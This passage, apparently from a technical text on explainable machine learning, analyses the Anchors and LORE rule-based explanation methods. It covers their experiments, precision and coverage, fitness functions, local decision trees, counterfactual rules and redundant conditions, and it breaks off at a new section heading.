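To test how well anchors predict a classifier's behavior on real cases, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who saw one explanation and then predicted the classifier's output on new cases. They used three datasets. "Adult" records whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, "recidivism" whether a released prisoner is arrested again, and "lending" whether a loan turns out bad. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees, and a neural network with two layers of 50 units.

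They generated an anchor and a LIME explanation for every case in the validation data and applied each explanation to the whole test set. Coverage is the share of test cases for which the simulated user makes a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that match the classifier.

With an anchor, the user predicts only when the case satisfies the premise. LIME gives no such limit, so the test included two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applies the linear model to every test case. The tuned user predicts only when the linear model's probability exceeds a threshold, which the experimenters chose to match the average precision of anchors. The table gives averages in percent.

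| Dataset | Classifier | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Adult | boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Adult | neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism | logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism | boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
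| Recidivism | neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lending | logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Lending | boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Lending | neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors were more precise than naive LIME in all nine rows, by 14 to 28 points, partly because the naive user must predict every case, including those far from the instance. Anchors reached the 95% threshold in seven rows and came close in the other two. The algorithm enforces the threshold on altered data rows rather than real ones, so these results are good evidence that the precision mostly carries over to real data for tables.

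Neither method clearly wins on coverage. Tuned LIME covers more cases in five rows and anchors in four, with LIME ahead for every classifier on the adult dataset and anchors ahead for every classifier on lending. The comparison favors LIME because the experimenters used the test set to choose its thresholds, while anchors reach their precision without this tuning. The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between classifiers on the same dataset, so a real user could not have guessed them.

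Low coverage is a bigger problem. For the neural network on the recidivism data, an average anchor applies to 1.1% of cases, so a user who has read one knows almost nothing about how the model classifies the other 99%. A user who wants to understand the whole model needs a well-chosen set of anchors. Simulated users also never misapply a rule, but real users might, so the paper includes a study with 26 students.

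### Long rules and conflicting rules

Anchors are least useful for close decisions. One person in the adult data is a married, white, male high-school graduate in a blue-collar job, and the classifier gives him a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000. His anchor has nine conditions:

- country is the United States
- capital loss is low
- race is white
- relationship is husband
- married
- age over 28 and at most 37
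- male
- high-school graduate
- blue-collar occupation

The data have twelve features, so the rule leaves out only his type of employer, capital gains and working hours. Almost any change to his features would flip the prediction, so a rule that holds 95% of the time has to exclude nearly all of those changes. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such an anchor shows little except that the case is near the decision boundary. They say a LIME explanation may be better here, although readers may still apply it to cases where it does not hold.

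Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also considered the possibility that two anchors with different outcomes apply to the same case. They thought this unlikely, partly because each anchor has such high precision. High precision limits this overlap but doesn't rule it out. Suppose one rule covers 20% of applicants, another with the opposite outcome covers 30%, and both have at least 95% precision under the same distribution. Every applicant covered by both must be an exception to at least one rule. The exceptions make up at most 5% of 20% plus 5% of 30%, so at most 2.5% of applicants can fall under both.

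This is a small share, but a bank with 10,000 applicants could have 250 people with contradictory explanations, and a full collection contains thousands of pairs of rules. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* concludes from its experiments that Anchors does not prevent such conflicts, and describes them as the most worrying of the rule-set defects it examines. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend warning the user about a conflict, investigating further and perhaps raising τ. A higher τ shrinks the possible overlap but makes the rules longer and narrower.

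### How the method behaves on text

Lopardo and colleagues examined whether Anchors picks the right words when the right answer is known. They analysed classifiers whose only input is a document's word counts, each multiplied by a weight that is higher for words that appear in few documents. They kept the default "UNK" replacement but, to make the mathematics manageable, used an exhaustive search instead of the beam search. Their version selects the shortest rule with sufficient precision and breaks ties by highest precision. The default code also searches for the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, since short rules tend to have higher coverage.

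If the classifier ignores a word, the exhaustive search never includes that word in an anchor. The default code can include such a word by chance, because it estimates precision from samples.

Another result is more troubling. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {"very", "good"}, as it should be. Now suppose the review contains "very" m times. If the rule fixes only "good", each "very" disappears with probability one half, independently of the others. The label changes only if all of them disappear, so

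precision({"good"}) = 1 − 2⁻ᵐ

For m = 4 this is 93.75%, which is too low. For m = 5 it is 96.9%, so "good" alone passes and becomes the anchor because it is shorter. Adding a fifth "very" therefore removes the word from the explanation, although the classifier still requires it. Lopardo and colleagues ran the default code 100 times on reviews with four and five occurrences and saw this happen, with some variation due to sampling. The shorter rule is correct under D because D almost never produces a version without "very", but a reader who applies it to a review that contains "good" but not "very" will be wrong. This would not happen if the algorithm removed all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does.

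For linear classifiers, the analysis predicts which words the anchor will contain. The search ranks words by their coefficient multiplied by their rarity weight, and adds them from the top until precision is high enough. To test this, Lopardo and colleagues compared actual anchors with the predicted words using Jaccard similarity, the number of words two sets share divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. For a logistic model, the similarity averaged 0.69 on restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp reviews and 0.32 on IMDB film reviews. For documents to which the model gave a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

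The difference arises because confident predictions stay the same even when many words are removed. Several short rules then pass the threshold, and the default code picks among them almost at random. The anchor for an obviously positive review is one of many adequate rules, so a word's absence from it is not evidence that the classifier ignores the word.

Neural networks gave similar results with the coefficient replaced by the derivative, which measures how fast the network's output changes as the word's value changes. The averages over all documents ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, so someone with access to the network could predict much of an anchor from the network's derivatives, without the thousands of queries that Anchors makes.

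### How much a rule with exceptions can establish

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, raise a more general objection. They start with all the classifiers that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. An explanation rules out some of these, and it counts as informative only if the remaining set is less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best-fitting classifier in the set can match random labels.

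Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with precision below 1 is not informative if the user knows only that the classifier is a decision tree, which could be of any depth. For any finite list of cases and any labels for them, some tree gives those cases those labels while the anchor keeps its stated precision. The tree does this by putting each listed case in a region so small that it has almost no effect on the precision. If the user also knows an upper limit on the tree's depth, the anchor becomes informative because the number of regions is limited. An anchor with precision of exactly 1 and positive coverage is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the label over a whole region.

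This result gives the exact methods of the previous section a larger advantage than a small difference in precision suggests. A refused applicant who satisfies a rule with 97% precision cannot prove from the rule that any other particular applicant would also be refused. But the result concerns which classifiers remain possible, and a user may only need a probability. If the classifier is fixed and someone draws a case at random from D(z | A), it has a 97% probability of getting the rule's label, however deep the tree is. "Not informative" is therefore too strong for everyday use, but fair for an auditor who needs certainty about specific people.

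### Cost and recent variants

Querying the classifier takes most of the running time, which matters more as classifiers get larger. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) saves queries by reusing rules from earlier searches. Each time it explains a case from scratch, it also stores an unfinished rule from the search, with a precision of about 0.8. For a new case, it looks for a similar stored case and adapts that case's rule. It first replaces each condition with the closest match in the new case, so "best" in one positive sentence might become "nice" in another. It then adds conditions until precision reaches 0.95. If it finds no similar case, it runs the ordinary search.

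| Classifier | Task | Anchors, seconds per explanation | MAnchors, seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | sentiment of reviews | 513 | 59 |
| YOLOv8 | image labels | 61 | 32 |
| Random forest | sentiment of reviews | 32 | 19 |
| Random forest | income | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Boosted trees | income | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The gain was largest for Llama 3, a small language model from 2024, where the method needed 87% fewer samples. The rules got slightly worse, with their average length for Llama rising from 4.3 words to 5.4 and their coverage falling from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which under their definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold. The 2018 setting of 0.05 would take more queries, so an explanation with the original level of confidence would take longer than 59 seconds.

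Other variants change what a rule can express. Yu and colleagues mention ReX (2025), which handles decisions that depend on a history of inputs, and ConLUX (2024), which builds explanations from concepts people recognise rather than from raw features.

Another way to reduce queries is to train one decision tree to imitate the black box and take all the rules from it. *ReasonX* does this and compares the method with Anchors on 100 test cases. Anchors took roughly ten to a hundred times as long, since it queries the black box afresh for every case. Its rules were shorter on average, but they had lower precision and coverage. As the required precision increased, the coverage of the anchors fell while that of the tree's rules rose. However, ReasonX also gave fewer answers at the higher settings, so its average coverage may have risen simply because cases with narrow rules dropped out.

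## LORE: generating neighbours and fitting a local tree

LORE trains a new, small tree for each instance, whereas ReasonX trains one tree to imitate the whole black box. LORE's tree only has to imitate the black box on cases similar to the instance, and the path the instance follows through the tree becomes the rule.

This works only if the boundary between the black box's two outputs is simple near the instance, even if it is complicated elsewhere. Pedreschi and colleagues think this is likely. If the boundary were complicated around every training case, they argue, the black box would be overfitting, or memorising its training data instead of learning patterns that carry over to new cases. But they assume the black box is good, and an auditor checking a bank's classifier cannot assume that. Their argument also shows only that the boundary is simple around some cases, which may not include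 the one that needs explaining.

### Why LORE makes its own training cases

LORE fits its tree to artificial cases, which it generates and then labels by querying the black box. It does not rely on the data that trained the black box, because outsiders rarely have it. Guidotti and colleagues also do not assume that such data exists, since the black box could be a set of rules that an expert wrote by hand.

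Random alterations of the instance often make a poor training set. Suppose the bank's classifier refuses an applicant and 970 of 1,000 random variations of her application. A tree that always predicts "refuse" would match the classifier on 97% of the variations, but it would contain no conditions and explain nothing. Learning the conditions that separate refusals from approvals takes many examples of each, all fairly close to the applicant. LORE aims to generate about 500 neighbours with the same output as the instance and 500 with the other output.

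### Breeding the neighbours

LORE finds these neighbours with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. The algorithm keeps a population of cases, scores each with a fitness function and produces new cases from the best ones.

1. Start with 500 copies of the instance.
2. Select the cases with the highest fitness.
3. Cross over some of them, with probability 0.5, by choosing two cases and two features at random and swapping the values.
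4. Mutate some of the results, with probability 0.2, by replacing feature values with random ones. Common values come up more often than rare ones.
5. Query the black box for the new cases, calculate their fitness and go back to step 2, stopping after 10 generations.

For example, crossover might swap the job and income of a 25-year-old clerk who earns 800 a month and a 30-year-old employer who earns 2,000, producing a 25-year-old employer who earns 2,000 and a 30-year-old clerk who earns 800. Mutation might then change the clerk's age to 27. The first crossover has no effect because the copies are all identical, so every new value must come from mutation.

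LORE runs the algorithm once for same-output neighbours and once for different-output neighbours. With 10 generations of 500 cases per run, the two runs take about 10,000 queries to produce 1,000 neighbours.

### Fitness and distance

The two runs differ only in their fitness functions. In these functions, f is the black box, x is the instance, z is a candidate neighbour and d is a distance between 0 and 1. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

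same-output fitness(z) = 1[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − 1[z = x]

different-output fitness(z) = 1[f(z) ≠ f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − 1[z = x]

| Case | Same-output fitness | Different-output fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Same output, distance 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Different output, distance 0.1 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 |
| The instance itself | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

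Without the last term, the instance would have a same-output fitness of 2, the highest possible, and the search could not improve on the copies it started with. The first term gives the output priority over distance, because any neighbour with the wanted output scores at least 1 and any other neighbour scores less than 1.

The best different-output neighbours are those nearest the instance, so they lie just across the boundary. The same-output function also rewards closeness to the instance, which does not draw cases towards the boundary. If the instance is far from the boundary, there may be few neighbours in between, and the tree can put its threshold almost anywhere in the gap. However, Guidotti and colleagues show a two-feature example in which the genetic algorithm places many more cases near the boundary than uniform random sampling does.

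The distance has to handle both categories and numbers. If h of the m features are categorical,

d(x, z) = (h/m) · categorical distance + ((m − h)/m) · numerical distance

The categorical distance is the share of categorical features on which the two cases differ. The numerical distance is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. If a loan application records age, income, job and car ownership, half the features are categorical, so each distance has a weight of 0.5. A neighbour with a different job, the same car ownership and a numerical distance of 0.1 is at a distance of 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.30. With the same job, it would be at 0.05. Changing a category always adds 1/m for m features, here 0.25, so changing the job from clerk to cashier adds as much as changing it from clerk to surgeon.

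### The local tree

LORE trains a decision tree on the two groups of neighbours combined, using the black box's outputs as labels. It builds the tree with C4.5, a standard algorithm that finds the test that best separates the labels, splits the cases by the result and repeats this within each subset. C4.5 chooses the thresholds for numerical features itself, so LORE does not need the bands that Anchors requires.

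Guidotti and colleagues check the tree with two main measures. "Hit" is 1 if the tree and the black box agree on the instance, and 0 if they disagree. Fidelity is the F1 score for their agreement on the neighbours. Suppose the black box refuses 500 of 1,000 neighbours, and the tree refuses 490 of those 500 plus five others. The black box agrees with 490 of the tree's 495 refusals, or 99.0%, and the tree reproduces 490 of the black box's 500 refusals, or 98.0%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two shares, 0.985.

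Fidelity is the easier test because it uses the same neighbours that trained the tree. The fitness functions mostly keep the instance out of the neighbourhood, so the hit score tests the tree on a case it has probably not seen. Hit also matters more to the applicant, because if the tree gets her case wrong, LORE gives her a rule for an approval when the bank refused her.

### Local trees against a global tree

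The 2018 experiments used the adult income data, the German credit data and compas, a dataset of over 10,000 defendants with risk scores from a commercial program. The black boxes were a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Guidotti and colleagues trained them on 80% of each dataset and explained their outputs for the other 20%.

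In one comparison, a single global tree, trained on all the test cases with the black box's labels, replaced the local trees.

| Dataset | Tree | Hit | Fidelity | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | local | 0.942 | 0.992 | 4.7 |
| compas | global | 0.902 | 0.935 | 12 |
| german | local | 0.925 | 0.988 | 5.0 |
| german | global | 0.880 | 0.571 | 6 |

The difference in fidelity on the German data, 0.988 for the local trees and 0.571 for the global tree, is misleading. The global tree's hit and fidelity are measured on the same 200 test cases, and it agreed with the black box on 88% of them. But fidelity is an F1 score, which can be low despite high agreement if one output is rare. For example, 24 disagreements and 16 correct predictions of the rare output give an F1 of 2 · 16 / (2 · 16 + 24) = 0.571. Local trees avoid this problem because LORE balances their neighbourhoods.

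Hit gives a fairer comparison. The local trees lead by 4 to 4.5 percentage points, even though the global tree was trained on the cases it was explaining. They are also shallower, especially on compas, which makes their rules shorter. Guidotti and colleagues describe these results as averages over the three black boxes, but the hit rates for local trees almost exactly match the ones they report elsewhere for the random forest alone. LORE imitated the random forest less accurately than the other two, so its average lead over all three could be different.

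### Simpler ways to find neighbours

Another experiment kept the local tree but replaced the genetic algorithm with simpler methods. The averages cover all the datasets and black boxes.

| Neighbourhood | Hit | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.962 | 0.993 |
| 100 nearest test cases | 0.924 | 0.855 |
| Nearest cases plus random ones | 0.946 | 0.904 |
| The same, reduced by instance selection | 0.916 | 0.869 |
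| The same, balanced by random oversampling | 0.968 | 0.965 |

Random oversampling repeats cases with the rarer output until both outputs are equally common. It slightly beat the genetic algorithm on hit, and it raised fidelity from 0.904 to 0.965 without creating any new cases. Much of LORE's advantage over the other methods may therefore come from balancing the outputs rather than from the genetic search. The genetic algorithm's remaining lead in fidelity is hard to interpret, because each tree is scored on its own neighbourhood and some neighbourhoods are easier to fit. The lead was clearer for counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the output. Oversampling also needs real cases near the instance, which an outsider may not have.

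*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) compares a later version of LORE, which generates neighbours with a genetic algorithm, with a copy that generates them purely at random. The genetic version had a fidelity of 0.97 for random forests and 0.99 for deep neural networks, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 for the random version. However, the random version's rules for deep networks averaged 3.5 conditions instead of 7.0, and they covered 83% of their neighbourhoods instead of 55%. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that a tree trained on random neighbours captures a simpler version of the boundary. The shorter rules were also less precise, at 0.85 instead of 1.00.

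### Implausible cases and hidden settings

Mutation draws each feature's value separately, so it can produce a 22-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that artificial cases may ignore correlations, such as that between age and education. The tree learner gives unrealistic cases as much weight as realistic ones, so a split in the tree may reflect how the black box treats unrealistic combinations of values. Anchors is less prone to this problem because it copies all the altered values from one real person.

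LORE can run without the training data, but its mutation step requires the distribution of each feature. The 2018 experiments took these distributions from the test cases. An applicant who has only her own application would have to find out or guess how incomes, ages and jobs are distributed among the bank's customers.

Crossover and mutation are random, so each run produces a different neighbourhood. Small changes in training data can produce quite different trees, so two runs may give the same applicant different rules.

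Guidotti and colleagues call LORE "parameter-free", in contrast to LIME, whose users choose the number of features, and Anchors, whose users choose a precision threshold. LORE's users have nothing to set because its designers fixed the population size, the number of generations, the crossover and mutation probabilities and the distance function in advance. They chose the first two from tests on the German data, where fitness levelled off after about 10 generations and 1,000 neighbours gave a good compromise between hit and running time.

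The choice of distance can affect the rules. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues found that replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers, lowered hit on the German data from 0.966 to 0.938 and raised fidelity from 0.967 to 0.976. They considered the difference unimportant because the tree generalises over the individual cases anyway. The effect was larger in their 2022 tests on deep networks, though a user who sees only the fidelity would not notice it. Fidelity was 0.99 with both the normalised Euclidean distance and one based on mean deviation, but the rules covered 55% of the neighbourhood with the first and only 21% with the second.

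The published settings are also inconsistent. *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, a later journal article on the same method by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, gives the crossover probability as 0.7 instead of 0.5 and the share of each dataset explained as 30% instead of 20%. Yet its table of hit rates is identical to the 2018 table, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The crossover probability may not matter much, since varying it in the 2022 tests affected only the length of the rules.

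### Merging five trees into one

The 2022 version, called LORE_sa for "stable and actionable", deals with random variation by generating five neighbourhoods and training a tree on each. It then merges the five trees into one, because a vote among separate trees would not give a single path to use as a rule. Guidotti and colleagues chose five because explanations of similar cases differed least with that number of trees.

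Suppose five trees each have one split on income and approve applicants above 880, 900, 900, 920 and 950 respectively. The merging procedure first divides incomes into the ranges on which all five trees give constant answers. Between 880 and 900, one tree approves and four refuse, so the merged tree refuses. Between 900 and 920, three trees approve, so the merged tree approves. The procedure then removes any split that leads to the same output on both sides, which leaves a single threshold at 900. The merged tree always gives the same output as a majority vote of the five trees, so one unusual neighbourhood, such as the one that produced the threshold of 950, no longer determines the rule.

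LORE_sa also has new fitness functions, which use the black box's probabilities instead of just its labels. Write p(x) for the list of probabilities that the black box gives to the possible outputs for x, and l for the cosine distance between two such lists. For any z other than the instance,

same-output fitness(z) = d(x, z) + l(p(x), p(z))

different-output fitness(z) = d(x, z) + 1 − l(p(x), p(z))

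Lower values are now better, and the instance itself gets an infinite value. The table compares the old and new different-output functions for an applicant with a 0.9 probability of refusal. Every neighbour is at distance 0.1.

| Neighbour's probability of refusal | 2018 fitness (higher is better) | 2022 fitness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.74 |
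| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.32 |

Unlike the old function, the new one rewards neighbours for approaching the boundary without crossing it, which guides the search before it finds its first approval. But it also rewards clear approvals more than narrow ones. The neighbour with a 0.1 probability of refusal would still score higher than the one with 0.4 if it were up to 0.42 farther from the applicant, so the different-output neighbours may end up farther from the boundary than before.

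The genetic algorithm now runs for 20 generations, with a crossover probability of 0.7 and a mutation probability of 0.5. Selection comes at the end of each generation, so newly mutated neighbours must compete before entering the next one. If the merged tree's prediction for the instance differs from the black box's, LORE_sa starts again, which it did in 0.4% of cases. This removes the worst failure of the 2018 version, which could return a rule for the wrong output.

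Merging makes the rules less precise. Guidotti and colleagues compared it with an alternative that relabels each neighbourhood using its own tree, pools the five neighbourhoods and trains a final tree on the result. The merged tree's rules were shorter, with 4.0 conditions on average instead of 5.1, and covered 74% of the neighbourhood instead of 49%. But their precision was only 0.77, compared with 0.998 for the alternative. This is hard to reconcile with the test against random neighbours in the same paper, where LORE_sa's average precision was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every dataset and black box listed.

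Users of LORE_sa can also list features that must not change, such as age, and the program discards counterfactual rules that would require changing them. Mutation still alters the applicant's age in the neighbours, so the rule for her refusal can include it.

The 2018 version handles only tabular data and classifiers with two possible outputs. LORE_sa also handles classifiers with more outputs, and it generates neighbours for images and texts by removing patches or words, as LIME does. Guidotti and colleagues admit that these neighbours can be as unrealistic as LIME's.

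Five pairs of runs, with 20 generations of 500 cases in each run, take about 100,000 queries per explanation, ten times as many as in 2018. An explanation took 316 seconds on average across all datasets and black boxes, but only about eight seconds for a support vector machine on the German data. Generating neighbours took over 90% of the running time in the tests on support vector machines. The ten runs are independent, so a user with enough processors could run them in parallel, but this would not help someone limited to a fixed number of black-box queries.

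## LORE: reading rules off the tree's decision paths

Once LORE has trained its local tree, it can produce an explanation without querying the classifier again. The path the instance follows through the tree gives the rule for its prediction, and other paths give the counterfactual rules.

### From a path to a rule

A decision path is the sequence of conditions from a tree's root to one of its leaves, which hold the final labels. LORE turns a path into a rule in four steps.

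1. Start at the root and follow the branches that match the instance until they reach a leaf.
2. Collect the condition on each branch along the way.
3. Merge all conditions on the same feature into one.
4. Use the merged conditions as the premise and the leaf's label as the outcome.

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree for loan applications. It has seven leaves.

| Age | Job | Income | Output |
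|---|---|---|---|
| at most 25 | clerk | at most 900 | deny |
| at most 25 | clerk | over 900 | grant |
| at most 17 | other | any | deny |
| over 17, at most 25 | other | any | grant |
| over 25 | clerk | at most 1,500 | deny |
| over 25 | other | at most 1,500 | grant |
| over 25 | any | over 1,500 | grant |

The applicant is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. Her path through the tree follows the branches for age 25 or under, clerks, and incomes up to 900, and ends in "deny". This path gives the rule {age ≤ 25, clerk, income ≤ 900} → deny.

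Her path tests each feature once, so no conditions need merging. A 20-year-old with another job would meet two conditions on age, age ≤ 25 and age > 17, and step 3 would combine them into 17 < age ≤ 25. In general, a merged condition permits only the values that all the original conditions permit. Even if a path tests income five times, the rule needs at most one lower and one upper limit on income.

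### Finding the counterfactual rules

Every path that ends in the other label is a possible counterfactual rule. LORE counts the conditions the instance fails on each of these paths and keeps the paths with the lowest count, including ties. In the loan tree, four paths end in "grant".

| Path to "grant" | Conditions the applicant fails | Number |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, clerk, income > 900 | income | 1 |
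| 17 < age ≤ 25, other job | job | 1 |
| age > 25, other job, income ≤ 1,500 | age, job | 2 |
| age > 25, income > 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the top two. According to the tree, the applicant would get the loan if she earned more than 900 as a clerk, or if she had a different job. (The 2018 paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both rules, but it clearly means "grant".)

LORE also builds a changed applicant from each rule. It alters only the features that fail a condition and moves a number just far enough to meet it. One changed applicant is a 22-year-old clerk who earns slightly more than 900, and the other is a 22-year-old with a different job who still earns 800. Guidotti and colleagues contrast LORE with an earlier method by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which searches for a single nearby case with a different output. A rule describes a range of such cases. The rule about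 a different job, for example, applies at any income.

LORE counts failed conditions but ignores how large each change is. A clerk who earns 100 would get the same two rules as one who earns 800, although the first is much further from 900. LORE also discards every path that needs more changes than the minimum, even if those changes would be easier. If an applicant could get a loan either by doubling her income or by paying off a small debt and finding a guarantor, LORE would report only the first option. On the German credit data, its counterfactual rules required 1.8 changes on average, so a single change was often not enough.

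### Conditions that make no difference

The clerk's path rule is sufficient for the tree's output but not minimal, because it does not need the age condition. A clerk over 25 with an income of at most 900 reaches a different leaf, but that leaf is also labelled "deny", so the tree denies a loan to every clerk who earns 900 or less. The conditions {clerk, income ≤ 900} are therefore sufficient on their own. Neither condition can be dropped, because the tree grants the loan to a 22-year-old with the same income and another job, and to a 22-year-old clerk who earns 1,000.

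An unnecessary condition can mislead a reader who takes it as a reason for the decision. This applicant might wait until she is 26 and reapply with the same job and income, and the tree would deny her again.

The age condition is in the rule only because the tree tests age before the other two features. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an even simpler case, a tree that predicts whether people will play tennis. It tests humidity first and answers "play" if humidity is normal. If humidity is high, it tests the outlook and answers "play" only if the sky is overcast. The path for a humid, overcast day therefore has two conditions, but the overcast condition alone is enough, because the tree answers "play" on every overcast day.

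The excess can be as large as the number of features allows. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* with a function that returns "yes" if at least one of m features is present. For example, a bank might grant a loan to anyone who meets at least one of m criteria. Whichever criterion the tree tests first, passing it leads to "grant", and failing it leaves the same problem with m − 1 criteria. The tree therefore tests the criteria one after another, and its longest path to "grant" consists of m − 1 failures followed by one success. That success alone would have been enough. This is true for any testing order, so a better learning algorithm cannot avoid it.

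The proof is relevant to a criticism in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents a rival method. The paper calls the rules from LORE and a similar method, EXPLAN, overcomplicated, and blames the greedy way decision trees grow, choosing one split at a time without looking ahead. Greedy growth may well make rules longer, but it cannot be the only cause. Izza and colleagues also examined published trees from algorithms that search for the best possible small tree, and found superfluous features in 55 to 75% of the paths. One path in a tree for tic-tac-toe had five conditions but needed only two.

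They found the same problem in all 24 trees they took from textbooks, surveys and other publications. They then trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, and limited the Interpretable AI trees to six levels of tests. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one superfluous feature. The table shows six of the Interpretable AI trees.

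| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with superfluous features | Possible inputs that follow such a path | Superfluous share of the features on such a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Compas | 39 | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| German | 13 | 38% | 10% | 29% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| Car | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Pendigits | 61 | 0% | 0% | – |

The first three datasets are the ones Guidotti and colleagues used to test LORE. But the percentages do not carry over directly, because each of these trees describes a whole dataset, whereas a LORE tree describes one neighbourhood. LORE's rules for the German data had only 2.2 conditions on average, which leaves little room for superfluous ones. Longer rules, such as those LORE_sa gave for deep networks, are more likely to contain them.

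### Removing them

Izza and colleagues remove superfluous features one at a time. Their method resembles the deletion algorithm for neural networks, but uses a walk through the tree instead of a solver.

1. Drop age, and follow every branch that a clerk earning at most 900 could take. All of them end in "deny", so age stays out.
2. Drop the job as well. A 22-year-old with another job reaches "grant", so the job goes back in.
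3. Drop income instead. A 22-year-old clerk who earns 1,000 reaches "grant", so income goes back in.

The result is {clerk, income ≤ 900}. The table of "grant" paths gives the same result, because a sufficient condition must intersect every flipping set. The flipping sets here are {income}, {job}, {age, job} and {age, income}, and {job, income} is the smallest set that intersects all four.

The removal took an average of 0.06 seconds for all the paths of an Interpretable AI tree, which took 70 seconds to train, and 0.29 seconds for an ITI tree.

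The method removes only whole features, so a rule can keep a limit that has no effect. In the counterfactual rule {17 < age ≤ 25, other job}, the upper age limit is unnecessary because the tree grants a loan to everyone over 17 in the "other job" category. But the rule needs the lower limit, so the method keeps both.

Shortening a rule is also risky when the tree only imitates a black box. Dropping the age condition extends the clerk's rule to clerks of 60. LORE generated its neighbours around a 22-year-old, so the tree has probably learned from few people near 60, and the black box may treat them differently. The superfluous condition may have kept the rule within the region that the tree imitates well. Anyone who drops it should first query the black box on some of the newly covered cases.

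### Sufficient for the tree, not for the black box

Every input that satisfies a path rule's premise follows the same path to a leaf, so the rule is sufficient for the tree's output by construction.

The rule holds for the black box only as far as the tree imitates it. Suppose the bank's classifier grants loans to all clerks under 20, but none of the neighbours is that young. The tree would not include this exception, so the rule would be wrong about a 19-year-old clerk who earns 800. A leaf can also contain neighbours that the black box classifies differently. The tree gives them all the more common output, so the rule is wrong about some of the neighbours used to produce it.

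Guidotti and colleagues measured how well the tree and the black box agree on the neighbours that a rule covers. The F1 score averaged 0.959 across three datasets and three black boxes but, like fidelity, it was measured on the tree's own training cases.

### How often the counterfactual rules work

Counterfactual rules are much less reliable. Guidotti and colleagues tested them by giving the changed cases to the black box and checking whether it returned the output the tree predicted. On average, it did so 58.8% of the time. An applicant who made exactly the change LORE suggested would still have about a 40% chance of getting her old result.

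The F1 score averaged 0.756 on the neighbours that the counterfactual rules cover. The table compares the genetic algorithm with the simpler ways of finding neighbours from the previous section.

| Neighbourhood | Changed cases that got the predicted output | F1 on neighbours covered by counterfactual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.588 | 0.756 |
| 100 nearest test cases | 0.349 | 0.583 |
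| Nearest cases plus random ones | 0.494 | 0.712 |
| The same, reduced by instance selection | 0.501 | 0.708 |
| The same, balanced by random oversampling | 0.491 | 0.733 |

Most small changes to an application would leave the output unchanged, so a coin toss is the wrong baseline for the rate of 0.588, even though there are only two outputs. The genetic algorithm also did clearly better than the alternatives on this test, probably because it searches for neighbours just across the boundary. Its lead in F1 over random oversampling was much smaller.

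One likely reason for the failures is that LORE makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule, which puts the changed case right next to the tree's threshold. If the tree puts the limit for clerks at 900 and the black box's real limit is 950, a clerk earning 901 satisfies the rule but does not get the loan, while one earning 1,200 would. A small error in the threshold is therefore enough to make the changed case fail, even though the rule is right about most of the incomes it covers. The higher F1 score fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the two columns measure different things.

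The results also varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation of 0.42 for the changed cases and 0.40 for the F1 score, so a user cannot tell from the average whether a particular counterfactual rule is good. But LORE already requires query access to the black box, so a program could test each changed case with one extra query and discard those that fail. For numerical features, it could also try values further from the threshold and report the first that works.

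### Changes that nobody can make

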